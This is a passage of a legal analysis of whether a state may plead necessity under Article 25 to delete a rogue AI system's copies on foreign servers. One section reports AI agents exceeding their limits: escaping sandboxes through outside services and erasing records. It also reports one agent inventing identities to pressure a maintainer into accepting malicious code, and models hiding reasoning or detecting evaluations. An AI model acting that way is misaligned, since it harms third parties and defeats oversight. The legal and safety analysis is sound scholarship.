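A's grid would qualify under any of these approaches, and H would do better to argue about the peril.

### Acting for humanity as a whole

Some feared AI dangers would threaten everyone, not just one country. Article 25 refers to "an essential interest" without specifying whose, and the Commission's commentary extends the term to interests of the international community as a whole. The Commission decided against the longer phrase "international community of States as a whole", which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses to stress that states make international law. The shorter phrase is broad enough to cover an interest that belongs to people generally, such as human survival.

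There is little authority for pleading necessity to protect a common interest rather than the state's own. In 1997 the ICJ described the interest as that of the state pleading necessity, although Hungary was defending its own interest and the Court had no reason to consider any other. The Dutch statement also refers to an interest "of the state concerned". The seals and the halibut come closest to a common interest among the Commission's examples, because they were in waters that no state owned. But Russia and Canada were each protecting a stock near their own coast.

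Whether A can plead the interest of humanity will seldom decide a case, because a system that endangered humanity would also endanger A's population, and A could plead its own interest. The question would matter if the system in H had access only to a distant country's grid and A, with better engineers, wanted to step in. A state that acts unasked on behalf of others looks much like a self-appointed police force, the kind of abuse that critics of the plea have always feared. An appeal to humanity would not lower the standard for the peril either, because the commentary requires a grave and imminent peril whatever the interest may be.

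### How grave the peril must be

Schaller defines a peril as a situation in which harm is likely unless somebody takes preventive action. Its gravity depends on the scale and effects of the harm. The Tallinn experts say the peril must interfere with an essential interest "in a fundamental way, like destroying the interest or ...". They exclude mere inconvenience, irritation and minor disruption.

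The length of the blackout therefore matters. If A's operators could restore power within minutes, H would call the blackout a minor disruption. If they needed a week, water pumps, telephones and eventually hospitals would fail too. A needs an estimate from its engineers before it acts, and the estimate should be in writing. Arimatsu and Schmitt think that even temporary power cuts, if repeated, might justify the plea without physical damage, provided the other conditions hold.

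A grave peril does not generally have to involve physical damage. Germany accepts that large-scale functional impairment can create one, and the Czech Republic agrees that the damage need not be physical. The Netherlands gives the examples of an attack that makes almost the entire internet inaccessible and severe shocks to the financial markets. On this point the plea is easier to use than self-defence, because states still disagree about whether an operation that causes no physical damage or injury can be an armed attack. An AI system that corrupted the account balances in a country's banks could create a grave peril without physically damaging any machines.

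According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, indirect harm also counts if it is foreseeable and reasonably likely, for example when an attack on one supplier stops the factories that depend on it. Often nobody foresees how far a cyber operation will spread. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread far beyond its intended targets in Ukraine. Germany and the Czech Republic accordingly do not require a state to work out the total damage before it acts.

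Germany also holds that the more an essential interest matters to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. A threat to half of A's grid might then be enough, while a threat to a less vital service would have to be close to total. The idea is sensible, but it counts the grid's importance twice, first to make the interest essential and then to reduce how grave the peril must be.

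Arimatsu and Schmitt think gravity covers a threat's degree of certainty as well as its severity. If so, a lawyer could use the scale to argue that an interest as important as human survival lowers the required certainty too, so that even a small chance of catastrophe would be enough. Germany does not go that far. The Commission's text also counts against this argument, because a state must establish the peril objectively and not merely apprehend it as possible.

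### Three readings of imminence

"Imminent" most naturally means close in time. The Commission explains the word as "proximate", and Schaller describes the general understanding as harm that is identifiable, specific and likely to occur in the immediate future. A court can apply this test fairly easily, and A's 72 hours satisfy it. But the test might require a state to wait while a distant danger became impossible to stop.

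Another reading judges imminence by near-certainty instead of closeness in time. It comes from the ICJ's remark in the Danube case that a distant peril may be imminent if it is no less certain and inevitable for being far off. Schaller sees a spectrum, with harm that is just about to occur at one end and harm that is sure to come at an unknown date at the other. A peril can unfold over time. A cyber operation against banks or a stock market, for example, has some immediate effects, but the grave damage follows later, as people lose confidence in the financial system.

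The Tallinn experts adopted the "last window of opportunity" standard from the debate on self-defence. Under it, a peril is imminent when the chance to prevent it is about to disappear, even if the harm itself is far off. In their example, a state has reliable intelligence that a non-state group is going to launch a severe cyber operation, and it may lose the chance to stop the operation if it waits. Arimatsu and Schmitt take a similar view and would let a state act against such harm "however distant in time".

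The readings can give different answers. Suppose A learns that the system in H will copy itself to thousands of servers around the world tomorrow, and will probably attack A's grid within a year. The attack is neither close in time nor nearly certain. But A's last window to act may be closing, since after tomorrow A could no longer delete every copy.

Schaller objects that the last-window standard gives states too much discretion, because a government can easily claim that it had to act early or might not have had another chance. Schaller also doubts that the customary law of necessity contains this standard. Acting early also makes the rest of the plea harder to prove. When the harm is still far away, a state will struggle to show that the harm is probable and severe, and that no other way of preventing it will turn up.

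In earlier work on self-defence, Schmitt wrote that the last-window standard also requires a very high expectation that the attack will come. That brings the standard much closer to near-certainty and makes it much harder to abuse. But a government worried about AI might be tempted to drop this requirement. Software can copy itself quickly, so the window for deleting it can seem to be closing at any moment, and a government that considered only the window could justify acting against almost any system it distrusted.

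### Uncertain science and unpredictable decisions

Caroline Foster, in a 2008 article that Schaller discusses, argues for giving states more latitude when the science is uncertain. Ecological damage may take decades to appear and become irreversible long before then. Foster would therefore treat a peril as imminent once a state can reasonably conclude, "based on all the available scientific knowledge", that it must take preventive action. She would give states less latitude where the damage depends on what an individual does next, because that person can still decide not to act, whereas a natural peril may already exist before scientists can prove it.

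An AI system resembles a natural system in some ways and a human agent in others. Its behaviour follows from its software and the information it receives, and researchers can study both. But it also responds to events and chooses among possible actions, and its next step may be as hard to predict as a person's.

Schaller discusses a similar ambiguity in ordinary malicious code. A foreign program on a network may be there to spy or as the first step in a devastating attack, and it may go off automatically or need further commands from its author. Schaller finds this comparable in some respects to scientific uncertainty, but warns that giving states more latitude could seriously increase the risk of escalation.

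That caution seems right. If A deleted 40 programs by mistake, H would lose little. But the same latitude would apply to a government that shut down a whole data centre because it did not understand what was running there. Foster's test also would not help a government that had made no effort to find out, because the test depends on all available knowledge.

### The standard of proof

The Commission accepts that when a state pleads necessity, the peril has not yet occurred, and informed experts may disagree about whether it exists and how close it is. Some uncertainty does not rule out the plea, as long as the evidence "reasonably available at the time" clearly shows the peril. The Netherlands adds that the damage must be "objectively verifiable". According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state may act only when a reasonable state in the same or similar circumstances would act.

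None of these texts gives a percentage for how likely the peril must be. A sensible way to apply them is to ask A for clear proof of the system, its access and its preparations, which already exist, and then for good reasons to think that a blackout would follow, since a future event can only be shown to be probable.

Because of the words "at the time", A would not automatically lose if investigators later found that a programming error would have stopped the system before it reached the grid. The words "reasonably available" count against A if it did not look for evidence. Three days are enough to ask the developer for the system's records and to have a second team check the first team's analysis. A would also have to show its evidence to a court. If the evidence came from secret surveillance, A might have to choose between protecting the source and proving the plea.

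### An attack that has already begun

If the system had started to switch off A's substations, imminence would hardly be in dispute, and A could prove the peril from its own outage records. The Commission assumes in one remark in its commentary that in cases of necessity the peril has not yet occurred, which seems to cause difficulty. Arimatsu and Schmitt answer that it would be counterintuitive to deny the plea to a state that wants to stop further harm. The Tallinn experts agreed. A would still have to prove that the commands came from the 40 servers in H.

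AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have already acted against real targets without instructions to do so, though on a much smaller scale. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during cyber tests that involved real external systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into open-source software and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, according to the institute's account quoted in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after it had restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring (AI Security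 Institute, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*).

These incidents would help A if H argued that software attacks only when a person tells it to. They would do little to prove that the peril was grave, because an attempt to corrupt one software project is far less serious than a national blackout.

### Access without harm

In the worked case, the system has spread to H and has access to A's grid but has not cut the power. A can prove the access fairly easily, for example with records of logins to the control system. But access alone doesn't show what the system will do, since spies also break into grids without switching them off. A needs evidence of what the system is going to do, such as commands it has prepared, messages between its copies or a trial run on one substation. H will also ask where the figure of 72 hours comes from.

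A recent investigation suggests how much a team can establish in that time. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. Using only public data, they found that agents had entered staging environments, where developers test software before releasing it. They also found signs that agents had probed the websites of organisations such as the International Energy Agency.

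The explanation seems to have been mundane. The agents' original task was apparently to research public health and other data, and when they struggled to retrieve it, they used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Some of their tactics erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. A has one more day than the team had, as well as its own grid's records. But it would have to rule out a similarly mundane explanation for the logins, and some of the records it needs might be gone.

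The system's written reasoning, the text in which many models work through a task before they act, is becoming less dependable as evidence for A. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. An explicit plan to shut down the grid would still be powerful evidence. If A found no such plan, that would prove little either way, and A would have to argue from what the copies had done.

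A must also show that the system can shut down a grid, and recent tests provide some evidence of this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

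H could reply that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network during the test, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company network also differs from the control system of a national grid. Tests of one model are evidence about the system in H only if A can show that it is that model or one at least as capable.

Studies of self-replication matter less, because A can already count the copies. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) found that the best model it tested could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. Models have improved greatly since, so H could not treat those failures as present limits. The study would mainly help A explain how an AI system could have put itself on rented servers.

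If A has evidence of specific preparations and a date, it has a good case that the peril is close in time. If it can prove only the access, the 72 hours are a guess, and A would have to rely on the last-window standard, which a court might not accept.

### A dangerous model under its operator's control

Suppose instead that the system has never escaped, but its developer runs it in H and evaluations show that it could do enormous harm. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and the AI Security Institute considers that its own test supports the rating. A developer's own rating is useful to a government because the company can hardly deny later a danger that it announced. But the rating covers only what the model can do, so A would still have to prove that the peril is imminent.

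Tests of how a model tends to behave are slightly better evidence of that. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Testers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, and it attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Every action was simulated, and the testers had turned off the safeguards meant to block such activity. The result suggests the model could be dangerous if its operator lost control, but it is not evidence that the operator is losing control.

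The developer might offer reassuring risk ratings. In November 2026, for example, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low. But when the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would elsewhere, so a court would have reason not to treat a low rating as proof of safety. H would not need such proof, however, because A must establish the peril.

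A's plea would probably fail here on all three readings of imminence. The harm depends on a further event, such as theft of the model or failure of the controls, and A cannot say whether or when that event will happen. That would change quickly if the developer discovered that someone was copying the model, or that the model was copying itself, to servers outside the developer's control.

### A forecast of catastrophe

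General forecasts are even further from what Article 25 requires. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. In court, this would be expert opinion that loss of control is a serious possibility, which would help A if H dismissed the idea as science fiction. It would not prove that the servers in H pose a peril, because Christiano was not talking about any particular servers. Three years is also not close in time, and a high risk falls short of a certain and inevitable peril.

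Evidence of a trend has the same limits. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 systems, describes an extraordinary pace of development. This finding makes a future danger more plausible but does not identify a present one.

H would also find experts to support its case. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk but personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Both judgments can be true, because today's models may be safe enough while their successors are not. H could cite the first judgment against a plea based on a general fear of AI, but it would be much weaker against specific evidence. If A has records of the 40 copies inside its control system, an opinion about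 current models in general cannot show that those copies are harmless.

A high expected death toll does not satisfy Article 25. On an estimate like Hubinger's, a 10 per cent chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to an average of 800 million deaths, which is far worse than any blackout. That is a serious argument for regulating AI, but the ICJ required much more than a possibility. The argument also has no obvious limit, because any government that accepted the estimate could plead necessity against any data centre that develops advanced AI, at any time in the decade.

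## The "only way" requirement

Even if State A can prove that a blackout is imminent, its plea fails if it had a lawful way to prevent it. Article 25 requires the act to be "the only way" to safeguard the essential interest. According to Lahmann, most of the pleas that international courts and tribunals have examined failed on this condition.

### What "only" rules out

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if it has other lawful means, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". Crawford explained that "only" means "only". The state's only remaining choices must be to let the harm happen or to break an obligation.

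In the commentary, "way" includes cooperation with other states and action through international organisations, such as a regional fisheries agency. State A therefore cannot limit its search for alternatives to what its own engineers could do alone.

Even when a breach is unavoidable, the plea covers only what is strictly necessary. If deleting the 40 instances would protect the grid, the plea would not excuse shutting down the whole data centre. It also would not excuse A for copying other customers' files while its engineers had access, or for leaving itself a hidden way back in. Arimatsu and Schmitt infer that when several means are about equally likely to work, the state must choose the one that does the least harm to other states. If option 1 had a 90 per cent chance of success and option 2 had 95 per cent, A would have to choose option 1. If option 1 had only a 30 per cent chance, A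 could argue for option 2, but it would still have to answer for the hospital records and T's payments.

An expensive or disruptive alternative still counts, unless it would no longer protect the interest. Running the grid by hand for a few days might cost A hundreds of millions and leave some districts without power for an hour or two at a time, and A would have to accept that. If running it by hand caused a nationwide blackout, it would bring about the harm A was trying to prevent. The hard cases are in between, such as a week of long daily power cuts. Arimatsu and Schmitt accept only obstacles that in fact prevent a state from using the lawful alternative, which favours H.

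### Three pleas that failed

The *Saiga* was an oil tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. On 27 October 1997 it supplied fuel to three fishing boats about 22 nautical miles off a Guinean island. The next day a Guinean patrol boat fired on the tanker and arrested it. According to the tanker's logbook, it had already left Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Guinea convicted the captain of smuggling and tax evasion and confiscated the ship and its cargo.

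The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that Guinea had no right to apply its customs laws throughout that zone. Guinea also pleaded necessity, but the tribunal answered that, however essential Guinea's interest in tax revenue, extending its customs laws out to sea could not be the only means of protecting it, according to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999).

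Five years later, the ICJ's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* dealt with the barrier that Israel was building in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The Court was not convinced that building it "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel's interests. The reference to the route matters for A because A would have to justify the particular operation it carried out, not just show that it had to do something about the servers.

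In *DS2 v. Madagascar* (2020), an investment tribunal considered whether inaction by Madagascar's police could have been the only way to deal with the situation. It found that merely stating the idea showed it had no basis. A committee later ruled on an application to annul the award, with one member dissenting (ICSID, *Decision on the Annulment Application*, 2022).

All three were easy cases. Guinea wanted tax revenue, Israel had chosen one route among several possible ones, and Madagascar was defending a failure to act. None of them faced a 72-hour deadline, so the decisions confirm that the condition is strict without showing how a court would apply it in a real emergency. They are still a concern for A, because neither the ICJ nor ITLOS said in these cases what the state should have done instead, and A could likewise lose without learning which alternative it had overlooked. In the dam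 case, the ICJ did name alternatives, namely gravel and water treatment.

### Complex crises and hindsight

Paddeu and Waibel's *Necessity 20 Years On* (2022) argues that courts have made the condition virtually impossible to meet. Much of the evidence comes from investors' claims over Argentina's financial crisis. A government in such a crisis needs several measures at once, so a tribunal that looks at one measure in isolation and asks whether it was the only way will nearly always conclude that it was not.

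Hindsight makes the "only way" requirement harder to meet, because judges know how the crisis ended and can almost always see some better option. Paddeu and Waibel want courts to ask what the state could reasonably have known when it had to decide, and to consider only the options open to it then. Lahmann agrees and applies the point to cyber incidents. On this view, H could not defeat A's plea on this condition by showing that the system would never have reached the grid if A had updated its software the year before. H could raise that failure only under the separate exclusion for states that contributed to the situation.

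The law is less clear on honest mistakes about alternatives. Suppose investigators later discover that a night engineer at the data centre could have suspended the rental in ten minutes. The commentary's phrase about evidence "reasonably available at the time" concerns the peril, not the alternatives. Under the law on countermeasures, a state that takes them against the wrong state commits a wrongful act even if its mistake was reasonable, according to *Scenario 05* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit. H could argue that A likewise bears the risk of being wrong about the alternatives.

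The more lenient view seems better for necessity, because the Commission accepts that informed experts may disagree about whether the proposed means are the only ones. But it would protect A only if A had tried to find out whether there were other means. If nobody in A had telephoned the company, A could still reasonably have known about the night engineer.

The international lawyer Martins Paparinskis suggested in 2020 that state practice might gradually replace the "only way" requirement with "reasonable means". Lahmann does not find this far-fetched, given how governments struggled early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but sees no sign that states have begun to make the change. Lahmann also doubts that they should, because of the risk of abuse. The change would greatly help A, because deleting 40 programs to save a national grid is easy to defend as reasonable but much harder to defend as A's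 only option.

### One source does not mean one remedy

Lahmann doubts that the complaint about complex crises applies to most cyber incidents, because they usually have a single source that investigators can identify, at least in principle, which leaves the state few options. In Lahmann's example, malware causes such violent pressure swings in a Norwegian gas pipeline that the pipeline may burst within hours. Specialists trace the commands to one server near Moscow and think they could destroy it remotely.

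Because the attack has a single source, the example shows where Norway would have to act if it acted abroad, but not that it has to act abroad. A defender can also intervene at the target or on the networks in between. Russia's lawyers would ask why the operators could not take the controls offline or stop the flow by hand.

The danger may also no longer have a single source if the AI system copies itself. Once it runs in several countries, no one operation can end the danger, and the response starts to resemble the way a government handles a financial crisis, by combining several measures that would be useless separately. In the worked case, all the copies are in one building, so Lahmann's premise holds. But A still has at least six things to try before it deletes anything in H.

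### A's alternatives

H would probably argue first that A could protect its own grid by disconnecting the control systems, changing every password and operating the substations by hand. A needs nobody's permission to do this, and a utility that had practised it might manage it within a day. H could also point out that disconnecting the grid and deleting the instances work in much the same way, since both cut the link between the system and the switches. Neither measure will stop a program that the system has already planted inside the control network to cut the power on its own. A therefore has to explain why deletion would work when disconnection would not. It may have a good answer if its engineers cannot find every route the system uses, or if the grid cannot balance supply and demand without remote controls.

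Disconnection would not have to last long. A expects the attack within 72 hours and H's court order after 120, so a lawful measure would be enough if it started before the attack and lasted until the order arrived. If it started at hour 72, it would have to last 48 hours.

A could also block traffic from the data centre at its own borders, perhaps within an hour or two. This is lawful on almost any view, because A would be acting on its own networks and most of the people who lost access to services would be its own. Blocking alone is unlikely to succeed, since a capable system could send its commands through a machine in another country, but blocking combined with partial disconnection might succeed for two days. If a government may answer a crisis with several measures, H can point to a combination of lawful measures that would have been enough.

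The data-centre company could end the rental. This alternative may be the most damaging to A's plea, because it has the same effect as option 1 and the company has the right to do it. Suspending 40 instances might take minutes, but persuading the company might take a day. It may doubt that the caller represents A's government, fear a claim from its customer, or insist on waiting for the court. A can lawfully send evidence and offer to cover the company's losses, but it cannot use stolen credentials to end the rental from the company's control panel, because that would be another unauthorised operation in H. A firm refusal from the company would support A's plea, but an unanswered email would not.

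Police and incident-response teams can often reach the right person in another country within hours, while formal requests for legal assistance usually take much longer than A has. The faster channels are lawful, but an incident-response team generally cannot order a company to do anything. These channels are most likely to work by getting A's evidence to H's police or the company's engineers in time.

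H's court might also move faster if A asked for an interim order to suspend the instances instead of deleting them. A judge could grant that more readily because the company could restart the instances if the evidence proved wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt hold that a threatened state may not act alone if the host is willing and able to stop the attack, even if the threatened state has better technology. H is willing, but "able" must presumably mean able in time. Otherwise, a host could defeat the plea by offering help that would come after the blackout.

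Other states might help too. P could press its own company to act, or a friendly government could send engineers who know how to remove the system from A's control network. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts disagreed about whether such help counts as an alternative when the helping state has no duty to act. Most thought it does, so a state would have to accept an offer of lawful help that would work. A minority thought a state need consider only its own capabilities.

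The Commission's broad reading of "way" supports the majority. The minority has a practical point, because A knows what its own engineers can do and can only guess what others can. But on the minority's view, A could turn down a neighbour's offer to repair the grid and break into H's data centre instead, which is hard to reconcile with the word "only". A court could fairly expect A to accept any credible offer of help that would arrive in time and to ask the states most likely to help, beginning with P, but not to ask every government in the world.

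A gentler remote operation may also be a lawful alternative, depending on how the law treats intrusions that do little damage. According to International cyber law: interactive toolkit, the Tallinn experts agreed that making a system stop working can violate sovereignty, but they did not agree on how much loss of function is enough. If A could lawfully pause the 40 instances remotely, it would not need to delete them, so a permissive rule on remote operations would make it harder to plead necessity for deletion. France, by contrast, treats any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state as a violation, so under its view pausing the instances would also need an excuse.

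### Waiting for a court order

Suppose A has ruled out most of these alternatives. The grid cannot run disconnected, and the company will not act without an order. H's justice ministry now says that an emergency hearing could produce an order by hour 60, and A estimates a 70 per cent chance of that. With an order, the company will certainly stop the instances. Option 1 takes four hours and has a 90 per cent chance of success. The numbers are illustrative.

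If A deletes the instances at once, its chance of preventing the blackout is 90 per cent. If it waits until hour 60 and deletes them only if there is no order, it succeeds in the 70 per cent of cases where the order comes, and in 90 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent:

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.90) = 0.97

The system might attack while A waits. If the chance of an attack before hour 60 is 5 per cent, waiting has a 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92 per cent, chance of success. Waiting is then slightly safer than acting at once, and most of the time A would not have to breach anything. Option 1 is therefore not the only way on the first day, but it may be at hour 60 if there is no order.

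The two strategies are equally good when the risk of an early attack is about 7 per cent. At 20 per cent, waiting would succeed only about 78 per cent of the time. A could then argue that H's court no longer offered a real alternative, because waiting would add 12 percentage points to the risk of a national blackout. H would answer that states should accept some disadvantage before breaking the law. Under the commentary, A must ignore cost and inconvenience, but a greater chance of the harm it is trying to prevent is neither. No text specifies how much extra risk a state must accept to stay within the law.

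The outcome could therefore depend on A's estimate of an early attack, and A would have an incentive to exaggerate it. A court should examine how A's engineers reached the figure and whether they did so before the government decided to act.

### Copies in five states

Now suppose that copies also run in four other states and that any surviving copy can shut down the grid. Deleting the 40 instances in H would not reduce the peril, so H could correctly argue that the deletion was not the only way to protect the grid, because it would not protect the grid at all. A would have an answer only if deleting the copies in H would still help, for instance because they alone held the stolen passwords, or because deleting them would delay the attack until the other governments could act.

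A could try to delete the copies in all five states. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success in each, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing every copy is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If the same tool would either work everywhere or fail everywhere, the chance is 90 per cent. If A instead tries to delete only the copies in H and relies on the other four governments to obtain court orders in time, each with an independent 70 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 22 per cent.

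Arimatsu and Schmitt find no agreed threshold for how likely an operation must be to succeed. Requiring certainty would make the plea useless in technically complicated emergencies. But a mere prospect of success is not enough, because the operation infringes the rights of a state that may have nothing to do with the attack. The test is what a reasonable state would do, as it is for the evidence of the peril.

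Under that test, A could probably defend the operation with a 59 per cent chance of success if a national blackout were otherwise likely and no lawful measure had a similar chance. An operation with a 22 per cent chance is harder to defend, especially if a failed attempt could alert the surviving copies and bring the attack forward, a danger A would also need to estimate. A reasonable state would also check that it had found all the copies, since these percentages are correct only if there are no others.

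Paddeu and Waibel's objection to judging measures one at a time matters here because each of the five host states could bring its own claim and argue that deleting the copies on its territory would have achieved nothing by itself. If courts accepted that argument, A could never plead necessity against a system that had spread to several states, however slight each intrusion was. It would be fairer to judge the five deletions together.

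But a government could abuse that approach by adding measures it wanted for other reasons. A court could guard against this by asking, for each measure, whether the others would have prevented the blackout without it. If the copies in one of the five states had no access to the grid and no way of getting it, the plea should not cover deleting them. The rest of the response must also be realistic. If A knew that one of the five states would neither act nor let A reach the copies there, A could not justify deleting the copies in the other four as part of a plan that was bound to fail.

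### A plan of escalating steps

Like Yamaguchi, Lahmann wants states to prepare response plans that put milder steps first. A state may interfere with computers abroad only if purely defensive steps, such as disconnecting parts of a network or installing backups, are not enough. The plan should assess the risks of every conceivable measure before any incident.

In return, Lahmann would have courts presume that a state which had prepared such a plan acted as a last resort. A state that had openly followed its plan would get the benefit of the doubt even if later analysis found that a milder measure would have worked. This would reduce the unfairness of hindsight and give governments a reason to prepare.

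Nothing in Article 25 creates this assumption, so A could not count on it. A also writes the plan itself, and a government that wanted more freedom to act could describe every mild measure as unlikely to work. A court should trust the plan more if A had tested it in exercises, and especially if A had written it long before the dispute with H. Even then, how much benefit of the doubt A gets should depend on how good the plan is.

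Lahmann envisages states taking the steps one by one, quickly but in a controlled way. With only 72 hours, A would have to prepare the later steps while it tried the earlier ones. In the example with the emergency hearing, the plan would schedule the decision for hour 60, leaving four hours for the deletion and eight in reserve. For a system that can copy itself, the plan would also have to cover how A will count the copies just before it acts and what it will do if the number has grown.

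### Notifying the host first

Lahmann thinks that one of the steps a state should normally take before any intrusive measure is to notify the state from which the malicious activity comes. Lahmann relies on a 2021 report by a UN group of government experts, which says that the affected state "should" notify the other, and that the other should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has taken place. Acknowledging the notice does not mean agreeing with its contents. The UN norms are voluntary, so A would not breach international law merely by ignoring this one.

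Failing to ask H for help would still weaken A's plea, because A could then hardly show that H was unable to help. In the worked case, H already knows about the servers and has given its timetable, so A has largely taken this step. Lahmann describes the notification as a call for assistance, which differs from a warning that A is about to act. A second call at hour 60 would still be sensible, because H might have found a faster procedure or might consent to option 1 now that its court has failed to act in time.

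Lahmann makes an exception where there are strong indications that a call would be futile or counterproductive. A general worry that an AI system might intercept the message should not be enough. Evidence that the system was reading the justice ministry's email would be enough only if A could not reach H another way, such as by sending its ambassador to the ministry in person.

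## Harm to the essential interests of other states

Even if an operation is State A's only way to save its grid, A can plead necessity under Article 25(1)(b) only if the operation does not "seriously impair an essential interest" of any state to which A owes the obligation it breaks, or of the international community as a whole. In the worked case, this condition protects H's hospitals and T's payment system. Lawyers interpret this condition in two ways.

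### A weighing or a bar

On the first reading, the condition requires weighing the competing interests. The International Law Commission explained in its 2001 commentary that the interest relied on "must outweigh all other considerations" on a reasonable assessment. A would compare what it saves with what others lose. Manton similarly describes the plea as a defence for breaching an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State".

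On the second reading, which Arimatsu and Schmitt hold, a state cannot plead necessity for an operation that puts another state's essential interest at risk of serious impairment, even if the acting state faces a far greater danger. To do that much harm to H, A would need a justification based on H's own wrongdoing, such as a countermeasure.

The two readings give different results in a harder version of the worked case. Suppose that option 1 has failed and only a two-day shutdown of the data centre can save the grid. A's health ministry expects a blackout to kill 4,000 people. H's hospitals cannot work without their records and would have to close for the two days, and H's doctors expect 30 deaths. On the weighing reading, A would probably meet the condition, because an assessment that puts 4,000 deaths above 30 is hard to call unreasonable. On the bar reading, A's plea fails because closing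 a country's hospitals for two days seriously impairs an essential interest, regardless of the 4,000 deaths expected in A.

The bar is occasionally more lenient to A than the weighing reading. If a shutdown stopped work at thousands of small firms in H but harmed no essential interest, Arimatsu and Schmitt would automatically give A's interest more weight, because A faces a grave and imminent peril. On the weighing reading, the firms' losses would still count among "all other considerations", though they would rarely outweigh a national blackout.

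### Wording, commentary and purpose

The wording of Article 25 favours reading this condition as a bar, because it mentions only the harm to other states and does not compare it with anything. The International Law Commission's 1980 report shows that the draft article on distress, just before the one on necessity, excluded the defence if the conduct was likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". The Commission could have used the same formula for necessity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts also treated the condition as a limit. According to Schaller, their commentary calls it a "key limitation" that a state may not seriously impair the essential interests of affected states.

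A defender of the weighing reading would point out that the Commission introduced the weighing with the phrase "in other words", apparently to explain the condition rather than add to it. The exact wording of the Articles also carries less authority than that of a treaty. Sloane endorses the lawyer David Caron's warning that courts may apply the Articles word for word because they look like a treaty.

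The commentary is compatible with a bar on serious harm, however. A's interest might have to outweigh the competing interests, and A might also have to avoid seriously harming other states' essential interests. A pure weighing test is harder to reconcile with the article, because the words "seriously impair" would have almost no effect if A could harm H as seriously as it liked whenever its own loss would be greater.

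Case law does not settle the matter. The Commission cites the Danube judgment for the need to take the other state's interest into account, but both readings do that. Schaller notes that tribunals in most of the Argentine cases considered whether the breaches seriously impaired essential interests of the states to which Argentina owed its obligations. But those cases were about financial obligations and offer little guidance on hospitals.

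The best argument for weighing harms comes from the purpose of the plea. Arimatsu and Schmitt themselves write that the plea permits wrongful acts to minimise overall harm. A rule that accepts 4,000 deaths to avoid 30 does the opposite. They answer that some limits on what a state may do are absolute, because the state that suffers may have had nothing to do with the danger.

The bar also has practical advantages. Without it, A itself would weigh its own citizens' interests against those of the other state, and would do so in a hurry. The United Nations record of the Commission's 1980 debate shows that one member had doubts about an article that called for an assessment of the other state's interest. Counting lives would also favour large states. A country of 100 million people will nearly always have more at stake than a neighbour of one million, so a small state that hosts data centres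 would have little protection.

The better reading seems to be that the plea is barred, and A should plan on that basis. A court that found that result intolerable might avoid it without rejecting this reading, by finding that the disruption to H's hospitals was not a serious impairment.

The bar is also less harsh when the AI system threatens both states. If the system were about to disable H's hospitals as well as A's grid, H would have lost its hospitals anyway, perhaps for longer than two days. A could then argue that the shutdown impaired nothing. Article 25 does not specify a baseline for measuring harm, but the natural one is what would have happened without the shutdown. A would have to prove the danger to H as well as to itself.

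### When impairment is serious

Neither Article 25 nor the Commission's commentary defines serious impairment. A definition could start from the Tallinn experts' test for the peril that A faces, which must destroy an interest or make it "largely dysfunctional". It would be odd to give H's losses less weight than comparable losses to A. If A claims that two days without electricity would be a grave peril, it can hardly treat two days without hospital records in H as minor. But impairment is less severe than destruction, so H may have to show less harm than A does.

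The most obvious factors are how long the disruption lasts and how many people it affects. Most hospitals can manage for an hour without records, but after two days they will have cancelled operations and sent patients elsewhere. A disruption that is a local problem at one hospital out of fifty becomes a national problem if it affects all fifty.

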